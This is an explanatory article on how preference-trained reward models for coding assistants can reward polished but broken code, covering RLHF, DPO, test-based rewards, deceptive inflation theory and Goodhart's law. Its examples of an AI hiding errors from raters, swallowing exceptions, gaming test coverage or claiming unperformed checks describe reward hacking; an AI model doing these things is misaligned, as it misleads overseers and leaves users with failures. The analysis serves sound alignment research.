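# When reward models favour code that looks good over code that works

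## How coding assistants are trained on judgments of code

Coding assistants use large language models to write, edit and explain software in response to requests in ordinary language. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code among the commercial products. Developers train the underlying models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of prose and code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked answers to requests. In the last stage, usually reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

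A coding assistant can be trained on scores from running its programs against tests, or on judgments about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method that uses judgments. Judgments are available for almost any request, including the many that come with no tests, but a judge who reads a program for a few minutes may miss that it is wrong. The same judge can easily see surface features such as comments, tidy names and a neat layout, which a programmer can change without changing what the code computes. If judges reward these features, a model trained on their judgments may supply them whether or not the code works.

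### From two answers to a trained policy

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that averages a list of test scores, skips missing scores (which appear in the list as `None`), and returns `None` if there are no scores to average. The model gives two answers. Answer A reads:

```python
def mean_score(scores):
    """Return the mean of all recorded scores."""
    # Keep only the scores that are present
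    recorded = [s for s in scores if s]
    # Guard against division by zero
    if not recorded:
        return None
    # Compute and return the mean
    return sum(recorded) / len(recorded)
```

Answer B reads:

```python
def mean_score(scores):
    r = [s for s in scores if s is not None]
    return sum(r) / len(r) if r else None
```

A rater compares two answers to a coding prompt. Answer A explains each step and visibly handles the empty list, while answer B is terse, and the rater picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's label make up a preference pair.

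With many thousands of such pairs, a developer can fit a reward model, which is typically a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, write it for code as follows, where q is the problem, c⁺ the preferred program, c⁻ the other one and r the reward model's score:

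P(c⁺ beats c⁻) = σ( r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P over all the pairs. If the rater chose A, and the model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and the next adjustment would push A's score up and B's down more strongly. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. The label doesn't record the rater's reason, so a rater who traced the logic and a rater who liked the comments contribute the same information. Fitting doesn't require anyone to run the code.

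The reward model now stands in for the rater. The model under training is the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. For each prompt, the training process samples several answers from the policy and scores them. In the group-based methods now common, it then raises the probability of answers that beat the group's average and lowers that of the rest. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

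average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ the starting model, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

In the ideal solution to this problem, π(c) is proportional to π₀(c) × exp(r(c)/β). Suppose that A and B were the only possible answers, that the starting model gave each half of the time, and that their scores were 1.2 and 0.4. The trained policy would give A 69% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.2. A small difference in scores can therefore lead the policy to give one answer almost every time. If the difference in scores does not reflect a difference in quality, the reward can keep rising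 after quality has stalled or begun to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### True quality, human rating and training reward

Answer A is wrong. Python treats zero as false, so the condition `if s` drops zero scores along with missing ones. Given the list `[0, 100]`, A returns 100 and B correctly returns 50. For a student who scored zero on every test, A reports no average. The two functions agree on any list without a zero, so a rater who tries one or two ordinary examples will find nothing wrong.

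The example separates three quantities that *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines before testing the idea on human evaluators. True quality is how well the code meets the developer's goals, above all whether it does what the user asked on every relevant input. B is better by that standard. The human rating is how a person with limited time judges the code, and it favours A. The training reward is the number that training increases, and it is 0.8 higher for A.

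Wen and colleagues note that establishing the true quality of code typically takes experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive at scale, so developers collect quicker ratings. Keeping a person in the training loop is also too expensive, so they train the assistant against an automatic proxy for the ratings. Weaknesses in the raters' judgments can carry over into the ratings and then into the proxy.

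The reward model can also add weaknesses of its own. A second rater might spot the missing zero and choose B, but the reward model may still score A higher because commented code won most of the other pairs in its training data. The training reward would then be wrong even though the human rating was right. Favouring commented code can be reasonable. If A had used `is not None`, a rater could reasonably have preferred it as the easier function to maintain. The failure at issue occurs when appearance outweighs, or hides, the fact that the code does not work.

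### Best-of-n, DPO and test-based reward

A reward model can also affect an assistant's output without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Zhu and colleagues use these scores as a fast substitute for running every candidate, since scoring a program takes one pass through the reward model. If seven of eight candidates were plain and correct and the eighth resembled answer A, a reward model with a strong enough bias towards comments would score the eighth highest. A larger n makes it more likely that at least one candidate will match the reward model's bias.

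Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it at the head of a family of methods that update the policy directly on preference data. DPO rests on the ideal solution given above, read in reverse: if π is the best policy for some reward, then that reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, which leaves a loss written entirely in terms of the policy:

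−log σ( β log[π(c⁺)/π₀(c⁺)] − β log[π(c⁻)/π₀(c⁻)] )

Training on the pair above would raise the probability of A relative to B, compared with the starting model. The method is much simpler, but it depends just as much on the labels.

Test-based reward scores code by running it rather than by judging it. It is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based checker. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sample 64 answers to each coding problem and run each in an isolated environment against at most 50 tests. An answer receives a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so comments in the code do not affect the reward.

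Tests are still a proxy, because they check a finite number of inputs. A test that expects 85 from `[80, None, 90]` passes both A and B; only a list with a zero in it exposes the error in A. A test-based reward can therefore also favour wrong code when the tests miss an error, but adding a docstring does not make them more likely to miss it. To address this weakness in tests, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a program verifier and bases the reward on the share of required proof steps that a candidate satisfies.

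### Who supplies the preferences

Judgments of code traditionally come from paid raters. For the code portion of the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,857 comparisons from raters with work experience in software engineering. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. They could search the web but not use language models. The guidelines rank correctness above clarity, but they also instruct raters of code to assess whether it has enough comments and follows established style. Some of the preference for comments in such data therefore comes from the instructions given to raters.

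The raters' short written justifications support this. About 55% of those for code contained words related to correctness, and 38% contained words related to length or detail, compared with 31% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues think the instruction about comments probably explains the difference. They also report high agreement between raters, after removing outlying votes and pairs on which people disagreed widely. However, high agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because three raters who all overlook the zero in answer A would agree perfectly.

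Users also supply judgments, sometimes without meaning to. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, turns users' responses to its coding model during ordinary use into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. They checked the results by measuring, among other things, how often the model's edits stayed in the codebase and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Unlike paid raters, users have a stake in whether the code works. But most of this feedback arrives within an hour of the edit, and a fault like the one in answer A might take months to appear.

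The third source is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Wang and colleagues point to UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets labelled by GPT-4. They warn that the judge's accuracy limits the quality of such data and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers.

Some preference pairs are labelled without a judge. Zhu and colleagues label a program as preferred if it passes every test and as rejected if it fails any. For the reasoning version of the open model Olmo 3, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, assuming that the large one reasons better (*Olmo 3*, 2025). A bias in a reward model or a DPO-trained policy therefore does not necessarily come from human raters.

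### How recent coding models combine the rewards

In 2025 and 2026, developers have mostly used tests to judge whether code works, and preferences to judge qualities that tests cannot measure. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends this division, with preference rewards used for secondary goals and, where possible, given only to code that runs correctly.

Some recipes use different kinds of reward in sequence. Chang and colleagues train first on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and save RLHF against a learned reward model for last because they consider its reward the easiest to exploit. They call Bradley-Terry scores noisy, note that a higher score does not always mean a better response, and subtract a length penalty. Olmo 3 nearly reverses this order, training its reasoning model first with DPO on 200,000 prompts, about 23,000 of them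 on coding, and then with reinforcement learning that mixes checkable rewards with an LLM judge's scores.

Other developers combine tests with judgments of quality. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes a joint training stage for the larger model in which each sample goes to either a checker or a reward model, depending on the task. Solutions to competitive programming problems go to tests and score 1 or 0. Cursor rewards correctness, brevity and sound engineering practice, with further rewards for coding style and communication, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). During training, the developers noticed the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, which they cite as an example of the behaviour that leads them to add rewards partway through.

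A few developers use no preference judgments in reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing tasks that a program could check, so that noise from a learned reward model would not dominate training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) argues that rewards from unit tests suit most coding tasks, not only competition problems.

This division of labour makes training less likely to reward good-looking but broken code, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. Many of these systems still use judges for explanations, code reviews and loosely worded requests. A preference stage also changes the same parameters that the coding stage trained, so it can undo earlier gains. In a trial run by Chang and colleagues, RLHF on an unfiltered set of general prompts noticeably damaged coding ability, and they filtered the prompts before the final run.

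### Four claims

The argument that training on judgments produces attractive code at the expense of working code joins four separate claims:

1. Raters misjudge code. People with limited time rate some wrong programs too highly because the programs look good.
2. Learned scorers absorb the error. Reward models and LLM judges give surface features more credit than the quality of the code warrants.
3. Optimisation amplifies it. Training against such a score, or selecting by it, makes the favoured features more common.
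4. Working code suffers. The assistant writes programs that fail more often than they would have under a better reward.

Rater errors, bias in the reward model, the effect of that bias on the assistant, and a decline in how well its code works each need separate evidence. Raters' mistakes may be scattered, with one person overrating comments and another overrating brevity, so that a reward model fitted to all of them may learn neither preference. A reward model may favour comments even though no rater erred, because the commented programs in its training pairs happened to be better. A real bias in the reward model may have little effect on a policy constrained by a strong KL penalty or trained mostly on tests. And an assistant may start commenting every line while its programs work as well as before.

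## Theory: what raters reward when they cannot see whether code works

A rater who sometimes overrates wrong code may teach a model to write more of it, depending on which answers gain from the rater's mistakes and whether the model can produce more of those answers. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did. In their main example, an assistant installs software by running commands, some of which fail, and the rater reads a log of the output. The assistant can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard its error messages. If the log shows no error, the assistant may not have tried anything, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure.

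### How good the work looks

Let s stand for everything that happened while the assistant worked, and let G(s), the return, be how good that was by the rater's own values. G plays the part of true quality. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as the log, and forms a belief about what lies behind it. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater gives to s′ being what happened. The rater values the log at the average return under that belief, which is the observed return:

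G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The sum runs over every course of events s′ that could have happened. Two courses of events that leave the same log have the same observed return, however much their true returns differ.

The Bradley-Terry formula, with observed returns in place of scores, gives the probability that the rater prefers one log to the other. A standard reward model has no term for the rater's belief, so it treats each choice as if it were based on what actually happened. Since σ can be inverted, a 69% preference for one log implies a difference of 0.8 in observed return. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore recovers G_obs, up to a constant. Training against it maximises J_obs(π), the policy's average observed return, instead of J(π), the average true return that the developer wanted to maximise. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, which fits the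 policy to the same choices.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can be wrong about a course of events in either direction, so there are two errors to track:

Overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaged over everything a policy does, overestimation minus underestimation equals J_obs − J, the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is.

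Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, for which they use the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and its J are both lower, meaning that it keeps the rater better informed but performs worse as a result. They give the example of a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

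Neither definition refers to intent. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, said in the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) that he and his co-authors deliberately left out what the system knows or plans. Behaviour that a policy reaches by trial and error counts as deception if it earns better ratings by giving the rater false beliefs.

The main theorem compares a policy that maximises J_obs but not J with one that maximises J but not J_obs. If observations are deterministic, meaning that the same events always leave the same log, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

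In the proof, moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one lowers J and raises J_obs, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. Higher overestimation with higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with lower J is overjustification.

### Hidden errors and verbose logs

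In the installation example, the assistant first installs Nvidia graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1, and the drivers with CUDA 11. If the CUDA installation fails visibly, the total is −4, and hiding the failure lowers it by a further r. When the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability p_hide and otherwise assumes the assistant stopped after the drivers.

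Suppose that CUDA installs half the time, that r is 1 and that p_hide is 0.5. If the assistant shows its errors, its true and observed average returns are both 3.5, because the log shows the rater everything important. If it hides them, the true average falls to 3 but the observed average rises to 4.5, because a hidden failure could look to the rater like a sensible decision to stop. Training therefore selects the policy that hides errors, as it does whenever p_hide is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here.

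A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. If CUDA would install only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure values the resulting log at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA returns −2.5 on average, and the rater values it at −2.5 too. Training therefore selects the attempt, even though the assistant should have skipped it.

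The paper's second example involves overly verbose logs. The assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the NumPy installer reports only errors, so silence can mean either that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried it. A `--verbose` option prints proof of success, but the rater would rather not read the extra output. In this example, an attempt succeeds half the time and the extra output carries a penalty of 1. If the rater thinks silence has only a 10% chance of meaning success, training pushes the policy towards verbose logs. If the rater puts that chance at 90%, the trained policy doesn't install NumPy at all, because silence already earns most of the credit for a success and an attempt might produce a visible error.

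Lang and colleagues tested these predictions by fitting reward models to the choices of a simulated rater and computing the best policy for each. The behaviour switched where the formulas predicted it would in every hidden-error setting and in all but four of the verbose-log settings. The simulations support the algebra, but they have only a handful of possible states and don't show how often language models trained on real ratings behave this way.

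### What hiding and proof are worth

A simpler example with invented numbers shows the two failures separately. In it, 60% of installations succeed, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The rater scores a quiet log 0.7 whether or not the installation worked, and scores a visible error 0. A verbose log proves that the installation succeeded but lowers the value by 0.1, so a success with a verbose log is worth 0.9, which is also the rater's score.

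| Policy | Installs that work | True value | Average rating | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet success, visible error | 60% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Quiet success, hidden error | 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Verbose success, visible error | 60% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Verbose success, hidden error | 60% | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0 |

Hiding errors raises the average rating from 0.42 to 0.70, although no more installations succeed. The whole gain comes from the 40% that fail, which now receive 0.70 each. Hiding errors also removes the reward for making more installations work, because once no log shows errors, the average rating is 0.70 whether 30% or 90% of them succeed. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

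This version of hiding fits the definition of deceptive inflation, but it falls outside the theorem because it doesn't lower the true value, which is 0.60 either way. In practice, though, a user who doesn't know about a failure can't fix it. If a hidden failure were worth −0.1 and the rater still gave quiet logs 0.70, hiding would lower the true value to 0.56 and still raise the rating.

Verbose logs raise the average rating from 0.42 to 0.54 but reduce the true value from 0.60 to 0.54. Raters give 0.9 to a success proven by a log and only 0.7 to one without a verbose log, so providing proof produces a net gain in rating. An assistant that prints a full log when the installation works and nothing when it fails gets the highest average rating, 0.82.

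### Swallowed exceptions and needless comments

Lang and colleagues write about logs, not code style, so applying their theory to judgments of code is an interpretation. A code rater can usually see the whole program but may lack the time or skill to work out what it does. Emmons told Filan that limits on human reasoning partly motivated the paper, but that it makes no precise claims about them. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the theory broadly, to AI agents whose evaluators may lack the time and capacity to assess everything the agents did.

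A later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), applies more directly to code raters because it allows for a rater who sees everything and still misjudges a feature of it. The paper's example is the correctness of an attempted mathematical proof, and a rater can misjudge the correctness of a program in the same way.

On this reading, the closest equivalent of `2>/dev/null` is a swallowed exception. An exception is the signal that a program raises when something goes wrong, and code swallows it by catching it and carrying on without reporting it:

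```python
def load_settings(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except Exception:
        return {}
```

If the settings file is missing or damaged, this function returns an empty set of settings and the program continues. A rater who runs it sees no error message and may conclude that it works. Some users want a program to fall back on its defaults, so catching an exception isn't always a fault. It counts as inflation when the rater thinks the code has handled a problem that it has only hidden.

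Needless comments and scaffolding correspond to the verbose log. An assistant might restate each line in a comment, add a demonstration at the end, or write helper functions that nothing calls. If the code is correct, these additions can reduce underestimation by helping a hurried rater see that it is, but they leave the user with more to read and maintain. Comments that the user values are not overjustification, because they don't reduce the code's true quality.

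The same comment can contribute to either failure. In answer A, the function from the previous section that drops zero scores, the comment "Keep only the scores that are present" makes the faulty line below it look right. Above a correct line, the same comment would help the rater see that the line was correct. Counting comments therefore can't show which failure an assistant has learned unless someone also checks whether the code works.

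The theory also only partly supports the claim that code becomes less likely to work. Overjustified code may be tedious to read but still pass every test. Inflation doesn't have to increase failures either. In the table, 60% of installations work under each of the four policies. Failures should become more common where hiding a problem is easier than fixing it, or where a rater credits the assistant for work it never did, as in the NumPy example.

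### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that fully maximises the learned reward. In practice, training uses a finite number of comparisons, and early stopping or a KL penalty keeps the policy from fully maximising that reward.

Part of the argument holds without these idealisations. Lang and colleagues first prove that any policy with a higher J_obs and a lower J than another must show at least one of the two failures relative to it. This would apply to a half-trained model whose code looks better than the starting model's but works less well. If training improves both how the code looks and how well it works, the proof doesn't imply either failure relative to the starting model.

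The rater in the theory is also more consistent than real people: it has fixed values, computes averages correctly and makes random errors in exactly the pattern built into the reward model. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. They also construct a case in which no pattern of choices would lead to the best policy, because the best action usually looks identical to a worse one.

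A more questionable assumption is that the rater's belief stays fixed, so that the rater interprets a quiet log the same way whatever policy produced it. If the rater knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. With the numbers in the table, a rater who knew that the assistant hid every error would score quiet logs at 0.6, which is correct on average. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic because the rater's belief would have to change with every policy that training considered.

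Actual raters might gradually learn that quiet logs often conceal failures. That alone wouldn't stop the hiding, because a quiet log rated 0.6 still scores higher than a visible error rated 0. But it would widen the gap between a quiet success and a verbose one, which is rated 0.9. Once successes routinely came with verbose logs, the rater could learn that silence meant failure and rate it 0. Hiding would then gain nothing, but in this example overjustification would replace inflation, and the effort of proving every success would leave the true value at 0.54.

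Filan raised a similar difficulty with Emmons. A rater who thinks the system is probably deceptive will get overjustification, and one who trusts it almost completely will get deception, so it is hard for a rater to hold a belief that turns out to be true of the resulting system. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered choosing the rater's belief strategically to get better behaviour, but hadn't analysed how training would reach a good balance. He accepted that overjustification could be seen as a tax on caution. Filan compared it to costly signalling in economics, where people take on a burden to demonstrate a quality they really have, and Emmons pointed out that here the burden falls on the human.

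### Correcting for the rater's belief

Lang and colleagues propose building the rater's belief into the reward model. Suppose a developer knows that a rater who sees a quiet log thinks there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a hidden failure. If x is the value of a quiet success and y that of a hidden failure, a rating of 0.7 means that

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.7

The intended answer, x = 1 and y = 0, fits this equation, but so does x = 0.4 and y = 1.4, which would make hidden failures the goal. To decide between them, the developer needs ratings of a log that leaves the rater with a different belief, because more ratings of the original log would only give the same equation. If another kind of log leaves the rater 90% sure of success and gets a rating of 0.9, then 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9, and only the intended answer fits both equations.

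Lang and colleagues show that, in general, even with unlimited comparisons and when the rater's beliefs are known, the ratings determine the return only up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of changes to the return that average to zero under every belief the rater forms, and that could arise from adding up rewards for individual states. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, but the CUDA example does, because a successful installation leaves the same log with or without `2>/dev/null`. The ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, so a reward model can greatly overvalue the one with error messages suppressed and still predict every choice correctly.

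The researchers tried the correction in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had missed the best policy, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute the failure to ambiguity and one of the successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also prove that without ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. When there is ambiguity, some reward functions that fit the ratings perfectly can lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF would.

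The main practical obstacle is finding out what the rater believes, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody assigns a probability to every possible course of events in a complex task. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as how correct a piece of work seems. They also show the developer doesn't need an exact model of the rater if the model is flexible enough to represent the rater's real beliefs and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest using large pretrained models to build such a model, but leave testing the idea to future work.

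Another approach is to give raters better information. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap ratings with some expensive ones based on full information, or letting raters question the model about what happened, which would require a way to get truthful answers. Emmons recommends investing in tools for inspecting what an agent did on a computer, which would take developers' and raters' time. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators of a consultancy chatbot see a simulated outcome of following its advice before they rate it. With code, developers can often show raters a real outcome by running the program, but only for the inputs that someone thinks to try.

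## Theory: what happens when a flawed score is optimised hard

A reward model that gives comments too much credit can do harm only when a developer uses its scores to select programs or train a model. The amount of harm depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the score and on how the reward model's errors relate to correctness. Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, describes the general problem.

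### Four ways for a score to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind the law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus a random error, the highest-scoring items tend to have both high quality and an error in their favour. A reward model might rank one program above fifteen others partly because its variable names resemble those in programs that raters preferred. That program is probably better than average, but by less than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because selecting for high scores on any inexact measure also selects for error.

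In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose the programs in the preference data have between zero and ten lines of comments, and the ones with more comments are better on average. A reward model may learn that every line of comments adds the same amount, and then give its highest score to a program with sixty. The learned rule is too simple in this case, but in others the relationship itself changes beyond some point. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute, and writes tests that execute the lines without checking the logic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate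 because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Programmers who write docstrings may also test their work, because careful people do both, but adding a docstring to untested code raises the score without changing what the code does. Selection alone need not cause this failure, since best-of-n sampling that favours docstrings will also pick careful programs if the model's documented programs are its careful ones. Training can remove this correlation by teaching the model to add docstrings to everything.

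Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The coding equivalent would be a model that writes in a comment that it has checked every edge case, because an LLM judge gives programs with such comments higher marks.

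These mechanisms often occur together, and naming them does not measure the damage they do. A small numerical model can show when selection only wastes effort on appearance and when it makes code worse.

### Choosing the best of sixteen programs

Suppose that a policy's answers to one prompt vary in correctness, C, and appearance, A. Both follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the policy's average. The scorer adds them up but gives appearance double weight:

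S = C + 2A

Let ρ be the correlation between C and A across the policy's answers. The system samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the output from the starting policy is then 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), by the standard best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

If correctness and appearance are unrelated, the variance of S is 1 + 4 = 5 and its standard deviation is 2.24. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 3.95. Each point of score corresponds on average to a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in correctness and 0.4 in appearance, which counts twice. Picking the highest score therefore raises correctness by 0.79 standard deviations and appearance by 1.58. A scorer that measured correctness perfectly would have raised correctness by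 1.77.

Now suppose ρ is −0.6, so better-looking answers tend to be less correct. This could happen if elaborate programs give the model more places to make a mistake. The variance of S falls to 5 − 2.4 = 2.6, and the covariance between correctness and score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Correctness falls by 0.22 standard deviations while appearance rises by 1.53.

For any weight w on appearance, and with m for the expected maximum of n draws, the two changes are

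change in correctness = m × (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

change in appearance = m × (w + ρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

The denominator is positive, so the sign of the first line depends only on 1 + wρ. Correctness declines when wρ, the weight times the correlation, is below −1. At a weight of 2, that requires a correlation below −0.5. At a weight of 1 or less, correctness can't decline, because a correlation can't be below −1.

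| Correlation of C and A | Correlation of score with C | Change in correctness | Change in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | +1.33 | +1.67 |
| 0 | 0.45 | +0.79 | +1.58 |
| −0.4 | 0.11 | +0.19 | +1.53 |
| −0.6 | −0.12 | −0.22 | +1.53 |
| −0.8 | −0.45 | −0.79 | +1.58 |

The top three rows show weak failures, in which correctness improves but more slowly than appearance. The bottom two show strong failures, in which correctness falls. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that appearance grows faster than correctness whenever appearance's weight is above 1, unless the two are perfectly correlated. A strong failure also requires a fairly strong negative correlation between them.

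Appearance changes by almost the same amount in every row, so a developer who only noticed that programs had become more polished couldn't tell a weak failure from a strong one. Comparing how well programs worked before and after would reveal only a strong failure, because in a weak one the programs still improve. A weak failure is visible only by comparison with a better scorer, which at zero correlation would have improved the programs by 1.77 instead of 0.79.

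Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same slope for any normally distributed goal and error, even if the two are correlated. They assume the goal varies more than the error, which rules out a decline. In the example above, the error is 2A, which has a variance of 4, while correctness has a variance of only 1, so a decline is possible.

### Why a score can help and then hurt

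The model above can't produce the best-known pattern of overoptimisation, in which true quality rises at first and then falls. The expected maximum grows with n, from 1.03 for 4 draws to 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. But it multiplies a number whose sign never changes, so correctness either rises throughout or falls throughout.

Training with a KL penalty gives the same result. With a penalty coefficient of β, the ideal policy's average correctness shifts by (1 + wρ)/β. In terms of KL, this shift is the formula above with √(2 × KL) in place of m, so gains in this model grow with the square root of KL. At 1.84 nats, √(2 × KL) is 1.92, slightly more than the value of m for best-of-16.

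In this model, a strong failure is also easy to spot in advance. At ρ = −0.6 the score is already negatively correlated with correctness, so scoring a random sample of programs of known quality would reveal the problem. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) addresses a harder case, in which the score correlates with true quality under the starting policy but optimising it makes the policy worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this case as a formal definition of reward hacking. It cannot occur with normal distributions and a linear score, because the same covariance determines both the correlation and whether optimisation raises or lowers true quality.

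The linear model can fail because correctness saturates. A program can do no better than being correct on every input, but it can always have more comments. Once most candidates are near that ceiling, further gains in score have to come from appearance, and correctness levels off. Levelling off turns into decline only if excess does harm. Suppose x lines of comments are worth x − x²/20 to the user and the score counts the lines. Their value peaks at 10 lines and falls to zero at 20, while the score keeps rising.

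The distribution of the scorer's errors also matters, particularly how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a score as the true goal plus an independent error. The goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and could be the share of inputs that a program handles correctly. If the errors are exponentially distributed, selecting for higher scores raises the goal until it levels off. If they follow a power law, where huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, the goal rises and then drops sharply, back to its average without any selection. This happens because extremely high scores almost always come from huge errors, which carry no information about correctness.

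El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough guide that, under thick-tailed errors, even a score that correlates 0.99 with the goal can become counterproductive for anyone who keeps fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Best-of-16, which keeps about the top 6%, is past that threshold. But if the errors are independent of quality, they only bring quality back to where it was before selection. Quality falls below that level only if the largest errors favour bad programs, which might happen if a scorer gave the most undeserved credit to code that hides its failures. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which tighter selection drives the goal to its minimum.

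Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a KL penalty. They also prove that when the errors are light-tailed, true reward keeps rising as the penalty is loosened. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so heavy tails are a less likely cause of the declines seen so far. However, both proofs assume that the error is independent of quality, and a bias towards polished code may not be.

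The remaining explanation is that optimisation finds answers which the scorer rarely saw in training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time each, and a bad one (0.4) the other 2%. The bad answer has a feature that the reward model wrongly credits, so the scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

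| Answers sampled | Bad answer chosen | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

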